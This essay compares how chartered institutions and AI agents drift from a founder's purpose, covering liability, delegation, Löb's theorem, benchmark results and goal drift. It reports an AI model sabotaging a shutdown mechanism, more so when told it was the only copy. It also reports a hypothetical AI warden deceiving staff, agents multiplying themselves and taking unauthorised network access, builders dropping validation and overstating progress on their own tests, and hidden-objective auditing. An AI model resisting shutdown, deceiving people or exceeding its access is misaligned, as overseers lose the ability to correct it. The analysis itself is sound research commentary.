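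Personal sanctions can restrain a company when fines cannot. Suppose the manager would earn a £20,000 bonus from skipping the treatment steps, with a 20% chance of losing a career worth £500,000. His expected loss is £100,000, so he has good reason to refuse even though the company would profit. *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (O'Reilly, 2023) explains how companies undo this restraint by paying executives in share options, which gives them the same aim as the company they are supposed to restrain. If the manager's shares entitled him to a tenth of the company's £1 million gain, his own gain would rise to £120,000, which is more than his expected loss.

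### Competition as a cause of drift

Markets can also push an institution away from its purpose. Suppose two companies bid to supply the town, and one spends £50,000 a year testing kitchen taps for lead. If the council looks only at the price and the water leaving the works, it will choose the cheaper company. The careful company must then drop its tests or lose the contract, even if everyone there is devoted to clean water. Competition supports a founder's purpose only when buyers can tell whether a company is serving it and will pay for it to do so.

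Investors can have a similar effect, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a closely watched case. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary to raise money, capping investors' profits and keeping the nonprofit in control. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control. A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public aim, would run the business, and the nonprofit would pursue charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

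When OpenAI announced the plan, it argued that its mission required more capital than it had imagined, and that investors on this scale wanted conventional shares. The sums were large; Fortune (2025) reported that under the final deal OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. OpenAI could also point out that its formal mission had not changed. The nonprofit received shares worth about $130 billion, or 26% of the company, and OpenAI expects the nonprofit to gain more than anyone else from the company's long-term success.

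Critics of OpenAI's restructuring saw profit turning from a means of serving the mission into an end in itself. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the mission took priority over profit under the old structure, but under the new one it is guaranteed priority only in decisions about safety and security. The restructuring also removed the profit caps and the nonprofit's special right to govern artificial general intelligence. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The critics worry that this rewards the nonprofit for favoring speed when caution might serve the public better.

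OpenAI's final structure was better than its first proposal because the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit's oversight after "engagement and prompting" from the two offices. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, who may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. A committee of the nonprofit can block a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control, and its representatives must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice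 a year.

These powers may be weak in practice. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in a year. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Even so, Not For Private Gain considers the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

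The OpenAI nonprofit's power to correct the business has clearly weakened, because it can now overrule the business on fewer questions. A change of structure doesn't prove that the company's conduct has moved further from its mission, and a richer company might serve that mission better. But OpenAI's own explanation shows that the pressure came from wanting a structure that investors would accept. The attorneys general recovered part of what the nonprofit would have lost, after a review that took Delaware more than a year. A small charity under similar pressure would probably get much less of their time.

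### Who is liable for a built agent

Unlike a company, a built agent can't be a defendant. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes today's AI systems as the property of the companies that create them, with no legal rights or duties of their own. Utah and Idaho have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood.

The law therefore acts on the people and companies around the agent. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive gave member states until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law.

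These rules can still leave someone harmed by an AI agent with no one to sue. *Law-Following AI* gives the hypothetical example of a prison warden who deceives medical staff into withholding a prisoner's treatment. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably cover the damages even though it is immune from the lawsuit. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner can't sue it because it isn't a legal person. The medical staff aren't liable because they were deceived, and the state is still immune.

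Private owners are easier to sue, but *How to Count AIs* notes that they may be abroad, dead, unable to pay or hard to find. An owner may also have taken reasonable care and been unable in practice to foresee what the agent would do. The paper compares holding only the owner liable to a legal system in which people could sue Walmart for an employee's murderous rampage but could not sue the employee. When an AI system built the agent, a court has to take an extra step, tracing the harm first to that system and then to a person who may not know the agent exists.

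### Which agent did it?

*How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's connection. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody can say who was running the one that approved the connection.

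The paper separates two problems. "Thin" identity means tying each action to a human who can be held responsible. "Thick" identity means sorting AI systems into lasting units with stable goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit whose goal led to the harm. The paper illustrates the second problem with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna takes the blame for everything and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna won't restrain Betty. If each twin is satisfied as long as either of them succeeds, a court must punish both.

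It isn't clear which of these cases describes copies of a model. The paper cites experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told in the prompt that this was their only copy and they would never run again. The paper takes this as a sign that some models' self-interest extends to their copies. If so, deleting one copy is a weak penalty while others are running. But the prompt also made shutdown sound more dramatic, which could explain some of the effect.

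The paper's proposed solution is a corporate form for AI agents, the "A-corp". An A-corp would have AI managers, a registered human owner and property of its own, and its actions would count in law only if they carried its secure digital certificate. The AI manager holding the certificate could lend limited powers to other agents. If it chose badly, the A-corp could lose the money and computing power it needs for any goal, and over time badly run A-corps would go broke.

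This would help a court find a defendant, but the defendant might not have enough assets to pay damages. An A-corp is attractive partly because it keeps the owner's other property out of the agent's reach, and the owner would be responsible only for harm that he could reasonably have prevented. Unless the law also required more assets or insurance, an A-corp with £100,000 would still face an expected loss of only £20,000 in the earlier example.

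An A-corp also might not be faithful to its founder. The paper predicts that an A-corp's goals would match those of the AI systems that manage it. If the manager of the town's water agents had started to treat low repair bills as the goal, it would have good reason to recruit agents that shared this goal. The A-corp would then be easy to identify, but it would steadily pursue the wrong purpose.

### Agents that follow the law by design

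A different approach is to build agents that refuse to break the law, whatever they stand to gain. *Law-Following AI* compares this with a speed bump, which slows drivers without anyone having to catch and fine them. The law would give agents duties but no rights. Anyone who wanted to use an agent in an important setting, such as government, would first have to show that it follows the law. This is more practical than it once was because current models can read and reason about statutes, so programmers don't need to translate them into code.

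Giving AI agents legal duties isn't as strange as it sounds. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) looks to Spanish law for an existing analogue to an actor that has legal duties without being a full legal person. Making agents obey the law is the harder, technical problem. *Law-Following AI* accepts that current training methods can't guarantee obedience to the law or to anything else. It also notes that an agent perfectly faithful to its user would break the law if the user wanted it to. Demonstrating that an agent follows the law before deployment helps only if it behaves the same way afterwards.

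If the method worked, it would restrain even an agent that owned nothing, which fines cannot do. But most drift is legal. For example, the monitoring agent could obey every statute and still put off repairs to keep the bills down. Obeying the law also would not correct the misspecification in the benefactor's deed, because the water leaving the works was always within the legal limits.

### Giving agents something to lose

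Salib and Goldstein discuss future systems that can pursue long-term goals as well as people can. They argue that penalties would do little to deter such a system, because it would already expect its owner to switch it off or retrain it if its goals differed from the owner's. In the deterrence condition, s is only what the agent loses by getting caught. If the agent will lose everything next month anyway, s is close to zero.

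Salib and Goldstein describe the conflict between people and AI systems as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Promising not to switch the AI system off wouldn't help, because people couldn't credibly commit to keeping the promise as AI grew more capable. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. Each side could then gain from trading with the other and would lose those gains if it attacked.

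This works better the longer each side expects trade to last. Suppose a system could seize resources worth 100 by force, or earn 8 a year from trade. Ignoring interest, trade yields more if it lasts longer than 12.5 years. A system that expects a newer model to replace it in two years would earn only 16, so the prospect of trade wouldn't restrain it. Salib and Goldstein accept that conflict could still break out. Their argument also depends on people having something worth selling to AI systems, which they think will be true for longer than many expect.

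Rights of this kind could make an agent safer for outsiders without making it more faithful to its founder. The monitoring agent has no use for money except to keep the water clean, so a fine would mostly take money from the town's repairs. If the agent came to value its property for its own sake, fines would deter it more, but it would also have the kind of interest that made Michels's party officials cautious, and it might put off an expensive repair to protect its savings.

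### Agents with and without an accountable owner

Suppose the town's water company runs the monitoring agent itself. If the agent skips treatment steps, a court can fine the company £10 million, and the earlier calculation holds. The company therefore has good reason to read the agent's logs and limit what it can do. But competition in the company's market also affects the agent. When a rival offers a lower price, a manager can update the agent's prompt in a minute to tell it to cut costs, without persuading an engineer who might refuse.

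Now suppose the benefactor appoints no trustees. She puts £100,000 into an account with a cloud computing provider, sets the agent running and dies. No customer or investor is pressing the agent to cut costs, so it avoids one common cause of drift. But if it goes wrong for another reason, there is no owner to pay for the harm, and regulators may not know the agent exists. It would eventually stop when the money ran out, whether or not it was doing its job well.

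The cloud provider is the most promising place to restore a check, because the agent can't run without computing power. The provider could refuse to serve any agent that lacked a registered owner or insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their clients are, and weakens the incentive to take care when they can't. Compulsory insurance could work well for built agents if insurers understood the agents' logs well enough to set a fair price.

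As far as outside checks are concerned, an agent inside a solvent company is about as likely to drift as the company itself, because it faces the same threat of fines and the same pressure to compete. This would change if the company moved the agent into a subsidiary with few assets and courts did not make the parent pay. Lasting drift is more likely in an agent with no accountable owner, because nobody outside has both the duty and the means to correct it. The comparison would reverse if the agent started with a well-specified purpose and competition was the main threat to that purpose, or if access to computing power depended on having an owner or insurer who would pay for the harm.

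## Written charters and program code

An insurer or regulator checking whether an institution has kept to its purpose will start with the founding document. The water trust has a deed of a few pages, which its trustees have to interpret. A built agent has a program, a prompt or a set of weights, which a computer runs exactly as they stand. The agent may still have as much room to stray as the trust, because "fully specified" can mean three things, and an agent can be fully specified in one sense but not in the others.

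### Three meanings of "fully specified"

Saying that an agent is fully specified can mean that everything that determines its behavior is stored somewhere. It can also mean that someone who has this record can predict what the agent will do, or that the record captures what the founder wanted.

An ordinary program's code is a complete record of it, provided that someone also keeps the software it relies on. A small program's behavior is also predictable. If the hourly water check reads three sensors, each with 1,000 possible values, a computer can try all billion combinations and list every case in which the program fails to order a repair.

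Larger programs are harder to predict. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, shows that no single method can correctly decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies a related limit on agents that try to verify a proposed change to themselves before adopting it. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, but even a program they understand completely may not do what the founder wanted. If its table of limits applies only to water leaving the treatment works, it will not detect lead in the water from people's kitchen taps.

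A prompted model's record has two parts, the context and the weights. A founder that rents the model from a vendor usually holds only the context. The model's behavior is much harder to predict than the small program's, because nobody can try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, the number of possible prompts 1,000 pieces long has about 4,700 digits. But a prompt may capture the purpose better than a table does. "Keep the supply safe to drink" covers the kitchen tap, even though the benefactor never thought about pipes.

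A trained successor's weights are an exact record, but they don't state its purpose in words. People learn what it will do mostly by trying it. Whether it has the right purpose depends on its training data, and the agents in the *Athanor* experiment rarely checked whether the answers in their training data were correct.

A record can also capture the founder's purpose without predicting how the system will behave. LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a system with a perfectly specified objective may still be misaligned if nobody can effectively monitor or verify its outputs. LaCroix adds that the people affected may want different things. The council may care most about the cost of water, and a family with lead pipes about its safety. A record that captures one founder's purpose can still leave these people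 in conflict.

### How people fill the gaps in a contract

In economics, the ideal of a complete contingent contract is an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why people can hardly ever write one. They can't think of everything that might happen, setting terms for unlikely events costs more than it is worth, and some facts can't be proved in court. Even a contract that looks complete, such as an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

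Parties sometimes leave gaps deliberately, because they expect to renegotiate when they know more or prefer to let a court decide later with better information. They may also leave out something easy to measure because paying for it would draw effort away from something that matters more. This is a reason for schools not to pay teachers by test scores. Similarly, a trust that paid its manager to keep repair bills low would give the manager a reason to skip needed repairs, which are harder to notice than a low bill.

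Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI designers are in the same position. They cannot write a reward function that gives the right score in every situation, so misspecification is routine and mostly unavoidable. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to score highly by circling the targets without ever finishing the race.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because other people help fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker paid for each box she carries across a room. If a vase is in her path, she walks around it even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers call such an unwritten obligation an implied term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

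A rule against breaking vases would not solve the problem. If the boxes held medical equipment for injured people, most onlookers would want the carrier to hurry, even if the vase broke. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want the machine to predict how a community would judge an action in its context, and to count a bad judgment against the action, instead of working from a fixed list of values.

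Language models now recognize unethical conduct fairly well, because they have learned from a great deal of writing about how people judge one another. They are less reliable at acting on that recognition. In one simulated consultancy, some agents recognized that a proposal was unethical and still let it through.

### A drought that the deed did not foresee

Suppose the benefactor's deed says the income is for "the upkeep of the treatment works and the mains". Forty years later, a dry summer leaves the river below the intake pipe. The works are in good order but have no water to treat. The town could bring in water by tanker for £30,000 a week, but the deed doesn't mention tankers.

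Human trustees would probably hire them. They know what a treatment works is for, and their neighbors would be furious if the trust sat on its money while taps ran dry. If the trustees were unsure of their powers, they could ask the Charity Commission. If the river never recovered, a court or the Commission could use English law's cy-près doctrine to redirect the trust's money to a purpose close to the original one.

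The same freedom can also allow drift. Trustees who are free to read "upkeep" as including tankers may later read it as including a handsome head office. Custom and the courts limit this only if somebody is watching the trustees.

An ordinary program can only do what its code specifies. If its table lists zero flow as a sign of a broken pump, it will order a repair every hour that the flow is zero, even if the pump works. At £400 a call-out, that comes to £9,600 for a full day. These needless repairs count as drift, even though the program hasn't changed.

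A model prompted to keep the supply safe would probably consider using tankers, but it might not be able to hire any because the founder connected it only to a list of repair contractors. Unless its instructions name someone to ask, it has nobody like the Charity Commission to approve or correct its interpretation of them. If the vendor replaces the model with a newer one, the new model may interpret the same prompt differently and act differently, but an auditor who compares this year's prompt with last year's will find no difference.

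A successor trained mainly on leaks and burst pipes might treat low flow during a drought as a leak, or it might draw on general knowledge from its earlier training and respond sensibly. The founder has to simulate a drought to find out, because the successor has no written clauses to check.

### How well AI systems specify the agents they build

A founding system also has to find out what its client wants. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, measured how well models do this. Each model acted as an applied scientist, a specialist who builds AI agents for businesses. A second model played the client, which had the policy documents but began with a broad description and gave details only when asked. The builder could explore a copy of the client's computer systems containing practice data. It then wrote and deployed an agent, which the researchers tested on data the builder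 had never seen.

The agents' seven tasks were checking supplier invoices, finding policy violations in commercial contracts, answering managers' questions from a customer database, turning customer calls into structured records, making slides, handling airline bookings and supporting bank customers. Builders could not guess some of the requirements. In the invoice task, the practice data lacked examples of several kinds of fault, so the builder had to ask about them.

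Each model built three agents for every task. The main score is the lowest result among the three agents on each test case, averaged over all cases. If the agents score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 on an invoice, that invoice counts as 0.2. If one of them doesn't work at all, the model scores zero for the whole task. This measure is strict, but it suits a founder that will build only once and can't be sure of getting its best attempt.

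Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 59.1%, in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software. It scored 55.7% in the researchers' software. GPT-5.5 scored 33.3% in OpenAI's Codex, and Kimi K3, an open model, scored 31.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B scored zero. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, which may well do better.

Low scores partly reflect hard tasks. Two people attempted each task with help from an AI assistant, and Srivastava and colleagues compared their average results with those of agents built by Opus 4.8. The people did much better than the agents on invoices (0.99 against 0.72) and worse on slides (0.54 against 0.70). Both did badly on banking (0.15 against 0.09).

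People drew out 83% of the requirements on the researchers' checklist by questioning the client, while Opus 5, the best of the models, drew out 65%. When the researchers removed the client and gave two Opus models the whole specification at the start, scores rose by 6.8 to 19.8 points, although the researchers did not test whether these gains exceeded the normal variation between builds. Even then, the best score was 62.5% and the agents were still unreliable, so unasked questions explain only part of the shortfall.

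Builders could write their own tests and revise an agent until it passed, but the tests were small and easy. In 86 of 132 builds, the agent reached a near-perfect score on its builder's tests, and in 26 of those it did so on the first attempt. For Opus 4.8, excluding builds that had no room to improve on their own tests, scores on the builder's tests rose by an average of 16.9 points, while scores on the held-out tests rose by only 3.2. The two scores usually moved in the same direction, so the builder's tests were of some use, but they greatly overstated the progress. A builder that has misunderstood its client will probably write the same misunderstanding into its tests.

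Some information was lost during building. In the researchers' software, one agent plans the work and a sub-agent writes the code, receiving only what the planner sends it. In 29 of 292 builds, the planner had the name of the data field that would hold an attached file but didn't pass it on. One planner, building an agent to review contracts, wrote that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The sub-agent's code looked for three field names, all wrong, so the finished agent never received the contracts. Contract-review agents with this fault scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others. The researchers counted only this detail because it is easy to trace, and other losses are harder to measure. Repeated hand-offs would create more chances for such losses.

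The client could also make the specification worse. When the researchers had the client push for shortcuts, builders mostly kept their position when it openly disagreed, but they complied in every measured case where it asked them to drop validation.

These results concern misspecification rather than drift, because the benchmark doesn't follow the agents over months of work. Anyone could read each finished agent's code line by line, yet many of the agents did not do what the client needed.

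### Why a successor's code does not settle whether to trust it

If the founding system has the complete source code of the more capable successor it plans to hand over to, it might hope to prove from the code that the successor will be safe. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced their paper, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, with similar goals, in a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor.

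In a simple version of their model, the founder uses a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, and opens a valve only after proving in that system that doing so is safe. It wants a successor that follows the same rule in the same system. By reading the successor's code, the founder can establish that the successor will open a valve only if it has a proof that doing so is safe. But the founder needs to know that opening the valve really will be safe, and for that it has to accept the general principle that any action the system proves safe is safe.

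The founder can't avoid this by checking every proof in advance, so it has to trust proofs it hasn't seen. If it could work out everything the successor would ever do, the successor would be no more capable than the founder.

Löb's theorem, published in 1955, states that if a proof system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", then it can already prove X. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

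Let X be the statement "it is safe to stop disinfecting the water", and suppose the system can prove that if X is provable, then X is true. Logicians can construct a sentence, L, that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then X is true". The proof then has four steps.

1. Suppose L is provable. The system can check proofs, so it can also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L gives a proof of X. So if L is provable, X is provable.
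2. The system accepts that if X is provable, X is true. So if L is provable, X is true.
3. That is what L states, so the system has now proved L.
4. Since L is provable, step 2 gives X. The system has proved that it is safe to stop disinfecting the water.

The same argument applies to statements that aren't about water. A system that accepted the principle for every statement could prove every statement, including false ones. A founder with a consistent system therefore can't accept the principle in general, so it can't approve even an exact copy of itself in this way.

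A founding agent can vouch for a successor whose proof system is weaker than its own. The founder's system can include an extra axiom stating that the successor's system is sound. The successor needs an extra axiom of its own to vouch for the next agent, and so on. If the founder starts with 100 such axioms and each generation has one fewer, each agent can prove less than the one before, and the chain ends after 100 generations.

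Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways around this loss. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes both as endless sequences of agents, in which each can justify starting the next and none falls below a set level of reasoning power. But both have odd features. In one, the agents come to believe that a standard set theory contains a contradiction. In the other, each agent trusts its successor for an unknown number of steps, which falls by one with each generation. The number can start as high as anyone likes, but the agents can't prove that it won't run out.

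*Paradoxes of rational agency* also considers a simpler precaution, in which the second agent is allowed to prove theorems but not to act. In the town, the new agent could recommend repairs while the old one kept control of the valves. This would be safer but would give up much of the benefit of having a successor.

Later work has changed the logic or given up the demand for proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into Löb's theorem, and offers two that avoid it. Armstrong had pointed out that the theorem doesn't apply to reasoning with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this point with results for agents that choose whatever they expect to turn out best. In the simplest case, the agent chooses one plan covering every situation. For any plan in which the agent rewrites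 itself, another plan produces the same outward behavior without the rewrite. If only outward behavior affects the outcome, the agent has no reason to prefer the rewrite.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has planned everything in advance never has to trust a later version that knows more. They also consider an agent that decides one step at a time, but they must assume that its separate decisions fit together well, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They describe their results as sketches and think such theorems are a long way from giving practical advice. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions another limited result, for agents that cannot finish every calculation. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

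Appointing a supervisor doesn't restore certainty either. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no general method can guarantee that a verified safety property will survive an agent's next change to itself. A supervisor that can also change itself has the same problem, and so does the supervisor's supervisor. The argument applies to supervisors as general and changeable as the agents they watch. It doesn't rule out verifying a simple lock that shuts a valve when the chlorine level falls, which doesn't need to understand the agent.

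These theorems probably matter less to the comparison with institutions than they seem to. Today's language models act without such proofs, and the benefactor had no proof that her trustees would be faithful, so she relied on evidence about their character and record. An AI founder can rely on the same kind of evidence about its successor, so Löb's theorem rules out a kind of certainty that human founders never had. Even a proof that a successor would keep its founder's goals would not correct goals that were misspecified.

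### Inspection, replay and testing

A stored agent allows some forms of correction that a charter doesn't. An investigator can stop the agent, copy it and run it again. A charter such as a trust deed records a few sentences of intention, and most of what determines the trustees' conduct is in their heads.

Suppose the monitoring agent put off an urgent repair in March. If the town kept the agent's weights, context and settings, an engineer could rerun the March decision. She could then delete the complaints about repair costs from the context and see whether the agent ordered the repair, whereas nobody can rerun a trustees' meeting without one of the letters the trustees read. If the agent consistently ordered the repair, she would have good evidence that the complaints had caused the drift. She would need many runs, because models often choose words partly at random and small differences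 in how hardware does arithmetic can change an answer. She would also need the same model, which the vendor may have withdrawn.

Founders can also test an agent in a thousand simulated droughts before releasing it, which a trust can't do with a new engineer. If the agent mishandles one drought in 500, a thousand independent trials have about an 86% chance of exposing the fault. This works only if the simulated droughts resemble real ones and the agent behaves the same way in a real drought. The tests in *AppSci-Bench* suggest that people other than the founders should also write trials.

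Weights are harder to inspect than code. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* distinguishes a structural description, which is enough to copy a machine, from a functional one, which would let a system predict how a change would affect its behavior. Weights are a complete structural description. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, aims to provide the functional one.

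Interpretability research has so far only partly explained how models work. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced some of the intermediate steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers. They reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, using several methods, while the team that could only converse with the model failed. That access clearly helped, but the teams knew they were looking for something wrong, and the researchers had planted it. The result doesn't show that an inspector could read an unknown successor's whole purpose from its weights.

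An ordinary program is less likely to drift than a chartered institution when its task is narrow and conditions are stable, because nobody can gradually interpret its code more loosely. The program is more likely to drift when conditions change, because it can't detect that its instructions no longer serve their purpose. Even then, the institution would be more likely to drift if the program passed unfamiliar cases to someone with the authority to amend it, or if the institution's trustees could interpret their charter without oversight.

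Prompted models and trained successors can fill gaps much as staff do, but they usually have no court or regulator to correct a misreading. They are therefore more likely than a well-supervised trust to drift through misreading. The risk would fall if founders kept every version, had outsiders write the tests, and replayed doubtful decisions before the agent acted on the same reading again.

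## Passing the purpose on through delegation and succession

A purpose that has been understood correctly still has to reach whoever does the work next. In the water trust, the trustees pass the purpose down to the manager, the engineer and the contractors, and each of them eventually hands over to a replacement. A founding AI system passes its purpose down to sub-agents through prompts, and forward in time through summaries of earlier work or the training of a successor. Institutions lose some of the purpose because people forget and retire. Built agents avoid most of these losses but have others.

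### Hierarchy and staff turnover

Suppose the trust has nine trustees who each serve nine years, with one replaced every year. Nine years after the benefactor's death, nobody on the board joined during her lifetime. The trustees still have the deed, but if she told people she cared about the water in their kitchens and never wrote it down, the current trustees know this only if earlier ones passed it on.

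The psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell reproduced this process in a laboratory in 1961. People in a dark room watched a still point of light, which seems to move, and called out their estimates of how far it went. The first groups included confederates of the experimenters who gave greatly exaggerated estimates, and the other members went along with them. The experimenters then replaced the members one at a time. Traces of the exaggeration lasted four or five generations after the last confederate left, before estimates returned to what people give without such prompting. A tradition can therefore outlive its founders, but it tends to give way gradually to what newcomers would have done without it.

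Formal roles slow this fading. In a similar experiment in 1977, the sociologist Lynne Zucker told some participants that they were part of an organization and that one of them held a named office. These participants passed the norm on more faithfully than those who thought they were judging the light alongside someone else.

Turnover can also help an organization correct itself. In James March's 1991 model of organizational learning, members gradually absorb their organization's official beliefs until nobody has anything new to teach it. When conditions change, a moderate flow of newcomers helps, because they know things their colleagues don't. For example, an engineer who arrives from a city with lead pipes may ask why nobody tests the kitchen taps.

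### A simple model of loss along a chain

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the idea of agency cost to agents that delegate to other agents. They assume that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, but they still expect a loss at each hand-off. The instruction is incomplete, the agent acts on information that the delegator never sees, and the delegator sees the results but not the reasoning. If each hand-off loses a share e of the intent that reached it, the share lost after k hand-offs is

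1 − (1 − e)^k.

With e = 0.03, each hand-off preserves 97% of the remaining intent. The loss is 14.1% of the original intent after five hand-offs, 26.3% after ten, and about half after 23. To keep the loss below 10% over a hundred hand-offs, each one could lose only about 0.1%.

The 3% loss per hand-off is an illustration, and Darapaneni and colleagues list how losses build up in real chains as an open question. The formula also leaves out correction. If a supervisor checks every hand-off and restores two-thirds of what was lost, the effective loss per hand-off falls from 3% to 1%, and ten hand-offs lose 9.6% of the purpose instead of 26.3%.

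The formula's second omission matters more for built agents. It assumes that each agent knows only what the previous one passed on. If every agent also reads the founder's original instruction, losses don't build up, and the tenth agent misses about 3% of the requirements, just as the first did. Trustees can reread their deed too, but a founding system can show every sub-agent its exact words with almost no effort. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that at least one agent in a chain check against an independent source, and that no agent receive wider authority than the one that delegated to it. The restriction on authority limits the damage from a misunderstanding but does not correct it.

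The formula also treats the losses as independent. If every agent in the chain runs on the same model, they may all overlook the same three requirements. The first hand-off then loses those three and later ones lose nothing more, so the total loss is smaller than the formula predicts. But a second chain built on that model would lose the same three, so comparing the two chains would not reveal that anything was missing. A trust's staff overlook different things, so they may lose more in total, but they are more likely to notice one another's omissions.

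### An agent's summaries of its own work

A single agent that works for long enough also has to pass the purpose on to itself. As *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes, the agent's context fills with old reasoning and results, and its performance falls sharply as the context grows. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the agent replaces the record with a summary and continues from that. According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction is now a routine part of long tasks and often happens well before the context is full. It can also happen at a bad moment, as in one web-research task where a summary made at a fixed interval erased four facts that the agent had already verified.

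*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) measured how well instructions survive this process. The experiment gave a model 20 project constraints, had it summarize the conversation, added more work, and repeated the cycle. After one summary, 91% of the constraints survived, after two, 62%, and after three, 46%. A constant loss of about 23% per summary would give the same final figure, but the actual losses were 9%, 32% and 26%, so the chain formula is only a rough fit. The model kept every constraint when it had the full conversation in its context, and also when the constraints were in a separate store.

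Where a constraint had disappeared, the model went back to its default behavior and carried on confidently, with no sign that anything was missing. This took three summaries, whereas the people in the dark room returned to their defaults over several generations of members.

The founder's opening prompt usually survives compaction, because most software keeps it separate from the conversation. Later instructions are more likely to be lost, because they may exist only in the conversation. If a council officer tells the monitoring agent in May to stop using a contractor whose repairs keep failing, the agent could be booking the same contractor again by July.

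### Holding a goal under pressure

An agent can also stop following the right instruction while it is still in its context. Arike and colleagues first measured this systematically in 2025, using their stock-trading simulation. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs in each condition. All four drifted to some degree under pressure towards the opposite goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 out of 1 when the prompt merely stated that the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions.

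Stronger wording helped every model. Drift fell significantly when the experimenters added that the assigned goal was the "one and only goal" and that the agent should ignore the other goal completely. In the hardest setting, the best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word-pieces in which models read text).

Arike and colleagues also told agents to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to their main one. For example, an agent might seek profit until the fund was large enough, then switch to cutting emissions. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards, partly by failing to sell shares they no longer had a reason to hold. The evidence suggested that the agents were pattern-matching, becoming more likely to continue their earlier behavior as the record of it grew.

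Menon and colleagues tested that explanation in 2026 by giving newer models another agent's record. Their score for the drift at step t is

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T,

where A is the money in shares that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in shares that work against it, and T is the total budget. With £80 of a £100 budget in the right shares and £20 in the wrong ones, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.2. An agent that invested nothing would score 0.5. Arike and colleagues had added up investments over the whole run, but this score uses only the current portfolio, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero.

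The newer models held their goal over 30 steps when they worked from their own record. The experimenters then had GPT-4o-mini run the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted, and gave its full record to another model, which ran the fund for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, both reliable on their own, took on the drift and generally made it worse. Models that reason at length before acting resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the correct goal but struggled to bring the portfolio back in line with it.

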